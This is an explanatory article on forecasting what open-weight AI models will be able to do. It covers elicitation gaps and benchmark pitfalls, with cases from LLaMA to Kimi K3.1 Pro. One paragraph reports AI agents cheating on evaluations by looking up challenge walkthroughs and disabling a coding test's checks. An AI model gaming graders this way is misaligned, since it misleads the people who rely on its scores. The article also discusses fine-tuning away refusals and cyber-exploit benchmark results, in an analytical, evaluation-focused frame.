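# Forecasting what an open-weight AI model will be able to do before it is released

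## What is being forecast and what a test score shows

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which were published in August 2025. Forecasting such a model means estimating, before its weights are public, how well it and the versions other people make from it will do some kind of work, such as repairing software or finding security flaws. The estimate has to come before release because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Some test scores are usually available by then, but they can overstate or understate what the model will be able to do, for reasons that start with how a developer makes a model.

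### How developers make a model

The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights after each mistake. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal from this data but has not been trained to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools.

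Post-training is all the training after that. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They may also use distillation, training the model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Finally, somebody adds a harness (or scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser, manages its context and controls when it stops. Whoever runs the model also sets a token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write in one attempt at a task.

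A benchmark score depends on the whole test setup as well as the model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports success rates on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Changing any of those settings can change the score, even if the weights stay the same.

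According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. This matters a good deal for open-weight models, because an outsider who downloads one can redo the post-training and add computation.

### What publishing the weights changes

The developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it because the model runs on servers the developer controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively sycophantic. It could not do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and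 colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its own copy of a model, but not the copies people have already downloaded. An update to an open-weight model also works only where downstream developers choose to install it, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers of such models have to set their margin of safety differently.

The other change is that anyone can continue training the model. Users can fine-tune it to remove its refusals or add new skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists greater customisability and the inability to rescind access among five properties that distinguish downloadable weights. A forecast therefore has to cover the modified versions people will make as well as the model the developer uploads.

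### Capability relative to effort

"What can this model do?" has no definite answer until someone says how hard people will try. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore ties elicitation, the effort to make a model show what it can do, to an adversary: testers should look for the score that the model would reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would put in. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, aims in its elicitation guidelines at the capabilities within reach of plausible post-training enhancement, rather than at the model exactly as it stands. Both ideas fit one definition:

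$$C(m,b)=\max_{p\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(p)\le b} S(m,p)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $p$ is a procedure, which covers prompts, harness, token budget, number of attempts and any further training. $S(m,p)$ is the average score on a fixed set of tasks when someone applies $p$ to $m$, $b$ is the budget, and $C(m,b)$ is the best score anyone can get from $m$ by spending at most $b$. The cost must include the labour of finding the procedure. When one group publishes a better harness, others can use it without paying to develop it, so $C(m,b)$ rises even though the model and budget are the same.

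A larger budget $b$ never lowers $C$, since it only adds procedures to choose from. But a budget large enough to pretrain a new model makes $C$ useless, because anyone with that much money can reach the new model's score whatever weights they start with. The useful budgets are therefore far below the cost of the original training, and the choice of $b$ among them is a judgement. An example protocol from METR (2024) allows a small team a few million dollars for a whole evaluation, only part of which is for elicitation. The DeepMind paper considers outspending the likely attacker, says this is probably too conservative, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

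The elicitation gap is then $C(m,b)-s$, where $s$ is the score that testers measured. Latent capability is ability that a model does not show in ordinary use but does show after elicitation that takes few resources compared with its original training. Papers define latent capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as latent only if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if it needs explicit training. That definition is too strict for open-weight models, because many people can do a short fine-tuning run on them. The definition in an older paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), is closer to what a forecaster needs because it allows fine-tuning to bring out a capability of the pretrained model, provided that the fine-tuning dataset is far smaller than the pretraining dataset.

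### Successes, failures and cheating

Suppose testers run procedure $p$ at cost $c$ and the model scores $s$. (A procedure may allow several attempts; pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ succeeds.) For every budget $b\ge c$, $C(m,b)$ is the maximum over a set of procedures that includes $p$, so $C(m,b)\ge s$. An honest success is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling noise, but only for the tasks tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions. It should do about as well on further questions from that set, but the score doesn't show how well it would do on a real network. It could do considerably better there, because users may find approaches that the testers never tried.

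A low score under $p$ limits only $S(m,p)$, not the maximum, which also covers procedures that nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart point to GPT-4 Turbo, which went from 5% to 71% on one kind of security task when another group gave it a new scaffold, and they conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. The same difficulty arises with a single failed task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the tester failed to invoke it.

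Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes a less absolute position, which is probably more useful. A test team can bound what a given adversary will achieve if the team has at least as much skill and labour. For instance, a hundred full-time contractors likely outmatch the lone attackers they stand in for. On that view, repeated failure by a strong team is evidence about $C$ at the budgets of weaker adversaries. But this argument assumes fixed conditions, and conditions change after weights are published. Post-training methods improve, and no team can stand in for the entire research community. Any developer can rerun its tests as methods advance, but only the developer of a closed model can restrict access if the results look worse.

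The lower bound also fails if the model succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model finds information that reveals the answer. For example, agents looked up walkthroughs of security challenges on the web. In grader gaming, a model exploits a flaw in the scoring. For example, agents disabled the checks in a coding test. Successes achieved by cheating appeared in at least 0.3% of transcripts on one security benchmark and 4.8% on another. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the rates were 0.1% for contamination and 0.2% for gaming. Most of these rates are too small to affect a forecast, but a bias of nearly five points is large enough to do so.

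Answers can also leak earlier, if test questions end up in the training data. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit of 255 ChatGPT studies whose testing exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. Either kind of leak raises the observed score above the $S(m,p)$ in the formula, so the inequality no longer follows.

### A finished model and an unseen successor

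A forecaster may face one of two quite different questions. The first is how high $C(m,b)$ goes for a model that has finished training, when the developer holds the weights on its own servers. The second concerns the next model, which nobody outside the developer has seen and which may not have finished training.

Anyone with access to the finished model can test it directly: they can run it, change the harness, raise the token budget or fine-tune it, and see how the score changes. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a biology test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It remains uncertain how much untried procedures would add, including those nobody has invented yet. Unless the developer gives them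 access, outsiders have only its published scores and perhaps a hosted version to query.

All the evidence about a successor is indirect. It consists of the scores of its predecessors and smaller siblings, the results of closed models that are some months ahead, and whatever the developer has disclosed about computing power and data. Barnett and Thiergart consider such forecasts unreliable. They note that developers' safety policies tend to assume that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear first and leave time to react, but argue that the dangerous ability might follow sooner than expected, that it might appear together with its precursor because both have the same cause, or that a breakthrough might produce it without the precursor. This is a strong argument against confident forecasts of particular abilities, but a weaker one against a wide interval on an average score.

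AISI found that open models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warns that this trend does not predict whether future open models will repeat the jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Three naive extrapolations

Naive extrapolation means taking a model's observed scores as its limit, or extending a line through them, without allowing for changes in elicitation or training. The crudest form, which treats today's score as the ceiling, assumes that the elicitation gap is zero and will stay zero. Few people would endorse that assumption, but many write as if it were true. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that test language models and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Of the full papers on reasoning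 models, only 21.2% disclose whether the testers had reasoning switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim without the elicitation details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Careful testers can also miss some of what a model can do. AISI expects that its own setup slightly underestimates the maximum capability of open models, since it did no elicitation specific to them.

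Drawing a line through a family's past scores at least allows for progress. The forecaster who does this assumes that testers measured every point in the same way, and that whatever raised the earlier scores will go on raising them at the same rate. Neither is safe. If the newest model had a larger token budget than the older ones, part of the slope is budget. If gains used to come from bigger pretraining runs and now come from post-training, as Bengio and colleagues describe, the old slope belongs to a process that no longer does most of the work. (A straight line also passes 100% sooner or later, which a success rate can't.)

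The remaining form adds the last generation's gain to the latest score. It assumes that the developer can repeat whatever produced that gain. Adding computing power might be repeatable, but teaching a model to reason at length for the first time happens only once. The next gain could be much smaller, or larger if a new technique comes along. This method is also the noisiest. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, measurement error alone gives the forecast, $2s_n-s_{n-1}$, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma$, or about $2.2\sigma$. Fitting a line to three evenly spaced scores and extending it one step reduces this to about $1.5\sigma$.

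### The four parts of the eventual score

A forecaster can avoid these mistakes by keeping apart quantities that have different causes. Write $C_0$ for the best score within the budget on release day, $C_t$ for the same thing at a later date $t$, $m$ for the finished model and $m'$ for its successor. Then, with $s$ the measured score of $m$,

$$C_t(m',b)=s+[C_0(m,b)-s]+[C_t(m,b)-C_0(m,b)]+[C_t(m',b)-C_t(m,b)]$$

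This is true by construction because the terms cancel. The parts are, in order, the measured score, the elicitation gap, the improvement after release and the change of generation. Someone who cares only about the finished model needs only the first three. METR's (2024) evaluation protocol accounts for improvement after release by adding a safety margin for later enhancements, whether by the developer or by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. When a model is released openly, outsiders can make these enhancements without stealing the weights.

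Percentage points are awkward for such sums because going from 90 to 95 may be harder than going from 40 to 45. One alternative is the compute-equivalent gain, which *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* defines as how many times more training compute would bring the same improvement.

Every number in this example is invented. A developer has made three models a year apart, Heron 1, 2 and 3, which scored 16, 34 and 40 out of 100 on the developer's default harness. Heron 3 is finished but unreleased. The forecast assumes a budget of $50,000 and a date one year after Heron 3's release, when Heron 4 is also out.

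| Part (all values invented) | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score of Heron 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Elicitation gap, from a better harness and a short fine-tuning run | +12 | 52 |
| Improvement after release, from a year of other people's methods | +8 | 60 |
| Change of generation, from Heron 3 to Heron 4 | +15 | 75 |

A forecaster who takes the score as a ceiling predicts 40. Repeating the last gain gives 46, and extending the line through all three scores gives 54. Suppose Heron 4 scores 55 on the default harness at launch. The line's forecast would be only one point off the launch score, but 21 points below what a user with $50,000 could get from the new weights, because extending a series of default scores predicts only the next default score.

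A forecaster can also overshoot. The developer may train Heron 4 to do things that Heron 3 could do only with a clever harness. (Barnett and Thiergart think future models may rely less on scaffolding, though they call this very uncertain.) If outside effort added 20 points to Heron 3's score but adds only 10 to Heron 4's, a forecaster who adds the full 20 to Heron 4's launch score of 55 will be ten points too high.

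Leaked answers can make even the first row wrong. If 10 of Heron 3's 40 points came from test questions in its training data, and good elicitation adds only 4 points to the remaining 30, then $C_0$ is 34 and the elicitation gap, measured from the published score, is −6.

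## What happened after earlier open releases

Some open-weight language models became far more capable within weeks or months of release, usually because somebody trained them further. Others never matched their developers' claims. A change of test can look like a change in the model, so it matters whether the early and late scores came from the same test.

### LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Like other base models, LLaMA tended to continue a text rather than answer a question, so anyone who tried it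 as a chatbot that week would have found it poor.

Cheap fine-tuning changed this in March. A Stanford team made Alpaca by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, team members preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. Later that month LMSYS, a group of university researchers, released Vicuna. They had spent about $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They used GPT-4 to score answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was more than 90% of ChatGPT's.

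That evidence suggested that a few hundred dollars could close most of the gap between a small base model and a leading commercial product. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, extra imitation data closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, while a larger base model helped considerably. The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without most of its knowledge. Imitation did work on narrow tasks that the training data covered well.

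LLaMA's elicitation gap was huge when $S$ was human preference but small when $S$ was an exam score. In February 2023, a forecaster could correctly have predicted that people would build usable chatbots from LLaMA within a month for the price of a laptop. But it would have been a mistake to raise estimates of LLaMA's exam scores to ChatGPT's level because of Alpaca and Vicuna, since the testers had measured preference and never re-ran the exams.

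### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and its base model on 26 December 2024. According to its technical report, the chat version scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American school mathematics competition. Twenty-five days later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which was trained from the same base model and scored 79.8% on the same competition.

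The paper on R1 also describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The training program rewarded correct answers and a set format, and used no worked examples from people. Its AIME score rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised it to 86.7%.

An outsider on 26 December would have seen a score of 39.2%, which then doubled on the same 30 problems. The often-quoted rise from 15.6% overstates the change visible from outside, because that score belongs to a base model with no training in how to present an answer, so some of the gain is probably just format. Starting from 39.2% understates the change, because DeepSeek had already distilled some reasoning from an early R1-type model into the chat version of V3. The token budgets also differ, since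 R1 writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

The extra training that produced R1 was also cheap. In a version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that it took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000. That is about 5% of the roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours used to train V3, a figure that leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Because R1 needed so little extra training, much of its mathematical skill counts as a latent capability of the base model, in the sense defined earlier, whether reinforcement learning added the ability or only brought it out.

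In December 2024, forecasters already had reason not to treat V3's score of 39.2% as a limit. OpenAI had shown with o1 in September that training a model to reason at length greatly raised mathematics scores, and in November DeepSeek itself had previewed a small reasoning model that it said matched an early version of o1 on AIME.

### Kimi K3 at release

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

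Kimi K3's general scores at launch agreed with each other. Moonshot AI acknowledged in *Kimi K3* that the model trailed the strongest closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, K3 came first in about seven of the company's 35 tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, which put it fourth overall. The Decoder also noted that Moonshot used one of three harnesses depending on the test. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example, Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness but took most rivals' scores from the official leaderboard, according to its model card.

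Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's cyber skills before the weights came out and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for milestones on the way to a working exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, at 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 samples, while the best models reached it on 20 on average.

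The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten.

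These numbers are less exact than they look. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% (the exact 95% interval), so it proves only that K3 can do it. Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests, and they based their estimate of overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Refusals probably didn't hold K3 back, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks, and the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards. The ranking of K3 well below the leading closed models therefore looks sound for K3 as it was in July.

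After the weights came out, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggested that K3 might have this weakness, and a similar one in mathematics, because it owes much of its performance to distillation. That would make it loosely similar to Alpaca. This is only a guess, and such weaknesses can have many other causes, including limited training on that kind of task.

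### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 100 days after K3. It promised the weights by 4 November and released them that day (5 November in Beijing), according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The new model has the same number of parameters as K3. Moonshot describes it as an upgraded K3 that used far more computing power in post-training, according to the Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

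The improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro ranged from very large to almost nothing, depending on the test. In the table below, most of Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro come from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. The scores for K3 come from several sources, including kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Who ran it |
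|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 13% | 65.7% | K3: tester not named; K3.1 Pro: Moonshot |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (the same for scientific work) | 7.1% | 38.1% | K3: the benchmark's makers; K3.1 Pro: Moonshot |
| xdev-bench-hard (software vulnerabilities, internal) | 33.3% | 81.0% | Moonshot |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon (internal) | 55.95% | 61.2% | Moonshot |
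| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 91.2% | 92.1% | Moonshot |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | Artificial Analysis |

BrowseComp had little room left for improvement. Kimi Code Bench had plenty, but the gain was only five points, on a test of long coding jobs that sounds much like Terminal-Bench. According to kv.by, Moonshot attributed one of the large gains, in K3.1 Pro's security skills, to security material in the training data and matching tasks in reinforcement learning. If that holds more widely, the size of a gain depends on how closely the new training resembles the test, much as Gudibande and colleagues found for imitation on narrow tasks. A forecaster who doesn't know what the developer is training on would then have trouble predicting which scores will jump.

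The last row is easy to misread because K3's index score fell from 57 in July to 44 by October with no change to the model. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of the index, which swapped Terminal-Bench 2.1 for the harder 4.0 and replaced a banking test with one on automating office workflows. codepointer cites Moonshot's figure of 88.3% for K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with the 13% on 4.0. Comparing K3's launch score with the 55 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* would therefore wrongly suggest that the new model was slightly worse.

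The gain on the same version of the index is 11 points. If all ten tests in the index counted equally, which is a simplification, the 53-point jump on Terminal-Bench would account for about five of those points, and the other nine tests would have to rise by only about six points on average. A large jump on one test is therefore compatible with a moderate rise in the index, and the index is the better guide to a task nobody has tested.

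K3.1 Pro gained 11 points over K3, close to the 13 points that K3 had gained over its predecessor, K2.6, on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that K3 had nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the index versions differ, but post-training appears to have added nearly as much as a new generation of pretraining. Using more tokens probably explains little of K3.1 Pro's gain, since kv.by reports that it wrote only 14% more output than K3 on the index tests.

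#### How much of the Terminal-Bench jump is real?

Benchmarks of this kind have had faults before. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, such as unclear instructions and faulty checks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their order (the rank correlation was 0.958). Similar faults could easily shift a score by ten points, but they could account for a 53-point gap only if they lowered K3's score a great deal and K3.1 Pro's hardly at all.

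That could happen if K3 kept hitting a limit. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 has recalibrated time and computing resources, and the remaining errors are mostly refusals and attempts that exceed the output limit. A wordy model might fail many tasks by exceeding that limit.

K3's score of 13% may have been too low. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where Terminal-Bench ran both models in the same harness, K3 and GLM-5.3 performed about equally well, scoring 7.1% and 8.1%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot's table gives GLM-5.3 41.8%. If K3 should have scored near that, the true gain is closer to 25 points than to 53. This is conjecture from two tests, and K3 may have had a weakness that version 4.0 exposed.

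Evidence from actual use supports a real improvement in the same area. Agent Arena, a ranking run by the company Arena, uses data from people's own sessions with AI agents to estimate how much better or worse each model does than average. The data covers whether users confirm that the job is done, whether they complain, and how often commands fail. IT之家 reports that K3 was 0.9% better than average and K3.1 Pro 5.1% better, based on more than 17,500 sessions. The score for running commands reliably rose from −4.5% to +7.9%, the largest rise among the measures reported for both models. Moonshot didn't design or run this test, which also gives a more modest picture of K3.1 Pro, ranking it 13th among all models.

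#### More than extra post-training

K3 and K3.1 Pro also differ in their attention layers, which relate each word to the rest of the text. K3 had 69 layers of "linear" attention and 24 of full attention, which takes more compute, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse attention to reduce the compute needed for long texts, according to IT之家. This probably did little for the scores directly, but it may have let Moonshot do more reinforcement learning on long tasks.

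Moonshot also seems to have done further mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the developer continues training the model on selected text. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed security material from both its mid-training data and its reinforcement learning tasks for K3.1 Pro. It probably would not have needed to filter the mid-training data unless the new model had gone through its own mid-training. The 11 points therefore reflect everything Moonshot did in those three months, and nobody outside the company can tell how much came from reinforcement learning alone.

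For a forecast, it matters more who could have done this, and K3.1 Pro doesn't show what an outsider with $50,000 could have got out of K3's weights in July. The software was available, since LMSYS released tools for reinforcement learning on K3 the day the weights came out. Hardware was a bigger obstacle, because a model of this size takes up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression. In the four-part sum from the previous section, K3.1 Pro therefore belongs mostly under the change of generation. But once Moonshot had published the new weights, everyone could start from them without paying for the training, and a forecast in July for "open-weight models by the end of the year" should have allowed for that.

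### Two ExploitBench scores

Moonshot's table lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench, while UK AISI and CAISI measured 32% for K3. The score probably did rise, but the two figures aren't comparable enough to show that it more than doubled in three months.

The government assessment's 32% for K3 and Moonshot's 74.7% for K3.1 Pro came from different testers, perhaps using different settings. A model tested by both would show how much the setups differ, but Moonshot's table leaves out K3 and GLM-5.2, the two models for which the government assessment states a score. The 41 vulnerabilities are also public, so a later model's training data is more likely to include discussion of them, though Moonshot's removal of security data may have reduced this risk. K3 reached 32% without once running arbitrary code, so the score includes partial progress, and 74.7% doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro can fully exploit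 three-quarters of the vulnerabilities.

Moonshot's internal test, xdev-bench-hard, is a better comparison because the same company ran it on both models. It uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. The score rose from 33.3% to 81.0%, but outsiders can't inspect the test, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. The independent evidence on K3.1 Pro, from Artificial Analysis and Agent Arena, covers general ability and everyday use. Until somebody repeats the government tests on the new model, it is reasonable to think that its cyber skills improved a great deal, but nobody knows by how much.

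As far as anyone can tell, the July assessment described K3 accurately, but it would have been a bad forecast of what people could download in November, because Moonshot then spent three months training the model further. The assessment was labelled preliminary and was not offered as a forecast.

### Reflection 70B and Llama 4

Developers' claims can also be too high. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small company, HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the best open-weight model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned to check and correct its own reasoning before answering. Shumer reported scores of 89.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 79.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

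Artificial Analysis tested the weights that Shumer had uploaded and found them worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. He replied that something had gone wrong with the upload and gave testers access to a hosted version. The hosted version did better, but the testers could not tell which model was answering. By October few people were still interested, but Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. He blamed a bug in the evaluation code for inflating two of the scores, and put the correct MATH result at about 70%. He also reported an MMLU score close to the original claim, so by his account the model was better than the first outside tests suggested.

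When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers to their question. Meta mentioned in its announcement that an "experimental chat version" had earned the place. That version wrote long, chatty answers that voters liked, and Meta didn't release its weights. When LMArena added the Maverick that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. The voters and the method were the same, so the drop reflects the difference between two fine-tunes. The drop is weak evidence of Maverick's ability on tasks that don't depend on pleasing a reader.

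Meta had also privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. With 27 variants and independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the top score will be about $2\sigma$ too high on average. That is probably too little to explain a drop of thirty places, and tuning for voters' taste is the likelier main cause.

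For both Reflection and Llama 4, the error was in the measured score $s$, the first term of the sum. Faulty code produced some of Reflection's scores, while Llama 4's score was sound but came from different weights than the ones released. The simplest protection is to have an outsider run the test on the exact files the developer will publish, which is often possible shortly before a release and always possible after it.

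### Why these cases give no frequencies

All of these cases are famous because something unexpected happened. Developers have published thousands of other open-weight models, most of which did roughly what people expected and drew little attention. A forecaster who relied on these cases alone would mistakenly conclude that first scores are nearly always far off.

Counting surprises in the written record of earlier releases can reveal little about how common they are if writers mostly cover surprising releases. Suppose writers cover 90% of surprising releases but only 2% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 releases are surprising, the record will contain 90 surprising releases and 18 others, so 83% of it will be surprises. If 300 are surprising, the share will be 95%, an increase of only 12 percentage points even though the true rate has tripled.

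The split between upward and downward surprises is no more trustworthy. An upward surprise happens only if somebody spends money on the model. R1 and K3.1 Pro exist because their developers kept training, and a model's latent capability stays hidden if nobody fine-tunes it. Downward surprises go unnoticed unless somebody checks the claim, and outsiders mostly check the claims that attract attention. Recent models have also had less time for anyone to improve them, so they may still produce upward surprises.

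To get frequencies, researchers would have to choose releases by a rule that ignores what happened afterwards, such as every open-weight model above a certain size in a given year. They would have to test each model at release and again a year later, when they would also test the best versions other people had made from it.

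## Starting from the lag behind closed models

We can't tell from famous cases how often releases surprise people, but release dates and benchmark scores exist for nearly every leading model, open or closed. These are enough to make a first forecast without knowing how a developer is training its next model. Forecasters call this taking the outside view, which means starting with how long similar things took in the past and considering the details of the present case later.

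Here the forecaster picks a level of performance $L$ on some test, then finds the date $T_c(L)$ when a closed model first reached it and the date $T_o(L)$ when an open-weight model first did. The difference is the lag. After repeating this for many levels, the forecaster adds a typical lag $\ell$ to the date of the newest closed result:

$$\hat T_o(L)=T_c(L)+\ell$$

With a lag of five months, an open-weight model should be able to reach in November a level that a closed model first reached in June. A forecaster can therefore estimate what the best open-weight model will be able to do on a future date by looking up what the best closed model could do five months before that date. This works only up to five months ahead, because looking further ahead requires forecasting the closed models first.

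### Months and points

People also measure the gap in points, as the difference between the best closed and best open scores on the same day. Either measure can change without the other. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the two best open-weight models at 54 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 30 April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60 and the next-best closed models at 57. The release of GPT-5.5 a week earlier had doubled the gap from three points to six. The lag in months didn't jump, because it depends on which older closed models the open ones had already matched.

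If closed models' scores rise by $r$ points a month, a lag of $\ell$ months is a gap of roughly $r\ell$ points. The gap in points can therefore shrink because open developers are catching up, because closed developers have slowed down, or because both are nearing the maximum score. Mozilla averaged the gap over several benchmarks and found that closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 in August 2024 and almost nothing in February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The lead later grew back to 3.3. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, between Mozilla's two near-zero measurements.

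The research group Epoch AI reports the lag in both months and points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11 points) behind closed models. These figures look inconsistent, since 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

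Most of the explanation is in how Epoch defines catching up. To allow for noise, Epoch resamples its benchmark scores many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This favors the open model, and if Epoch requires a strictly higher score instead, the lag grows to six months. Closed models' scores also rose unevenly. GPT-5.1, in November 2025, scored no higher than GPT-5 had in August, so open models didn't fall much further behind during those months.

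The six-month figure is the better one for forecasting when an open-weight model will probably equal a closed one, because the four-month figure gives the time until nobody can confidently tell them apart.

### Levels that no open model has matched

Some capability levels have no measured lag yet because only closed models have reached them. Leaving these levels out biases the estimated lag downwards, since the levels that take open models longest to match are the most likely to be missing.

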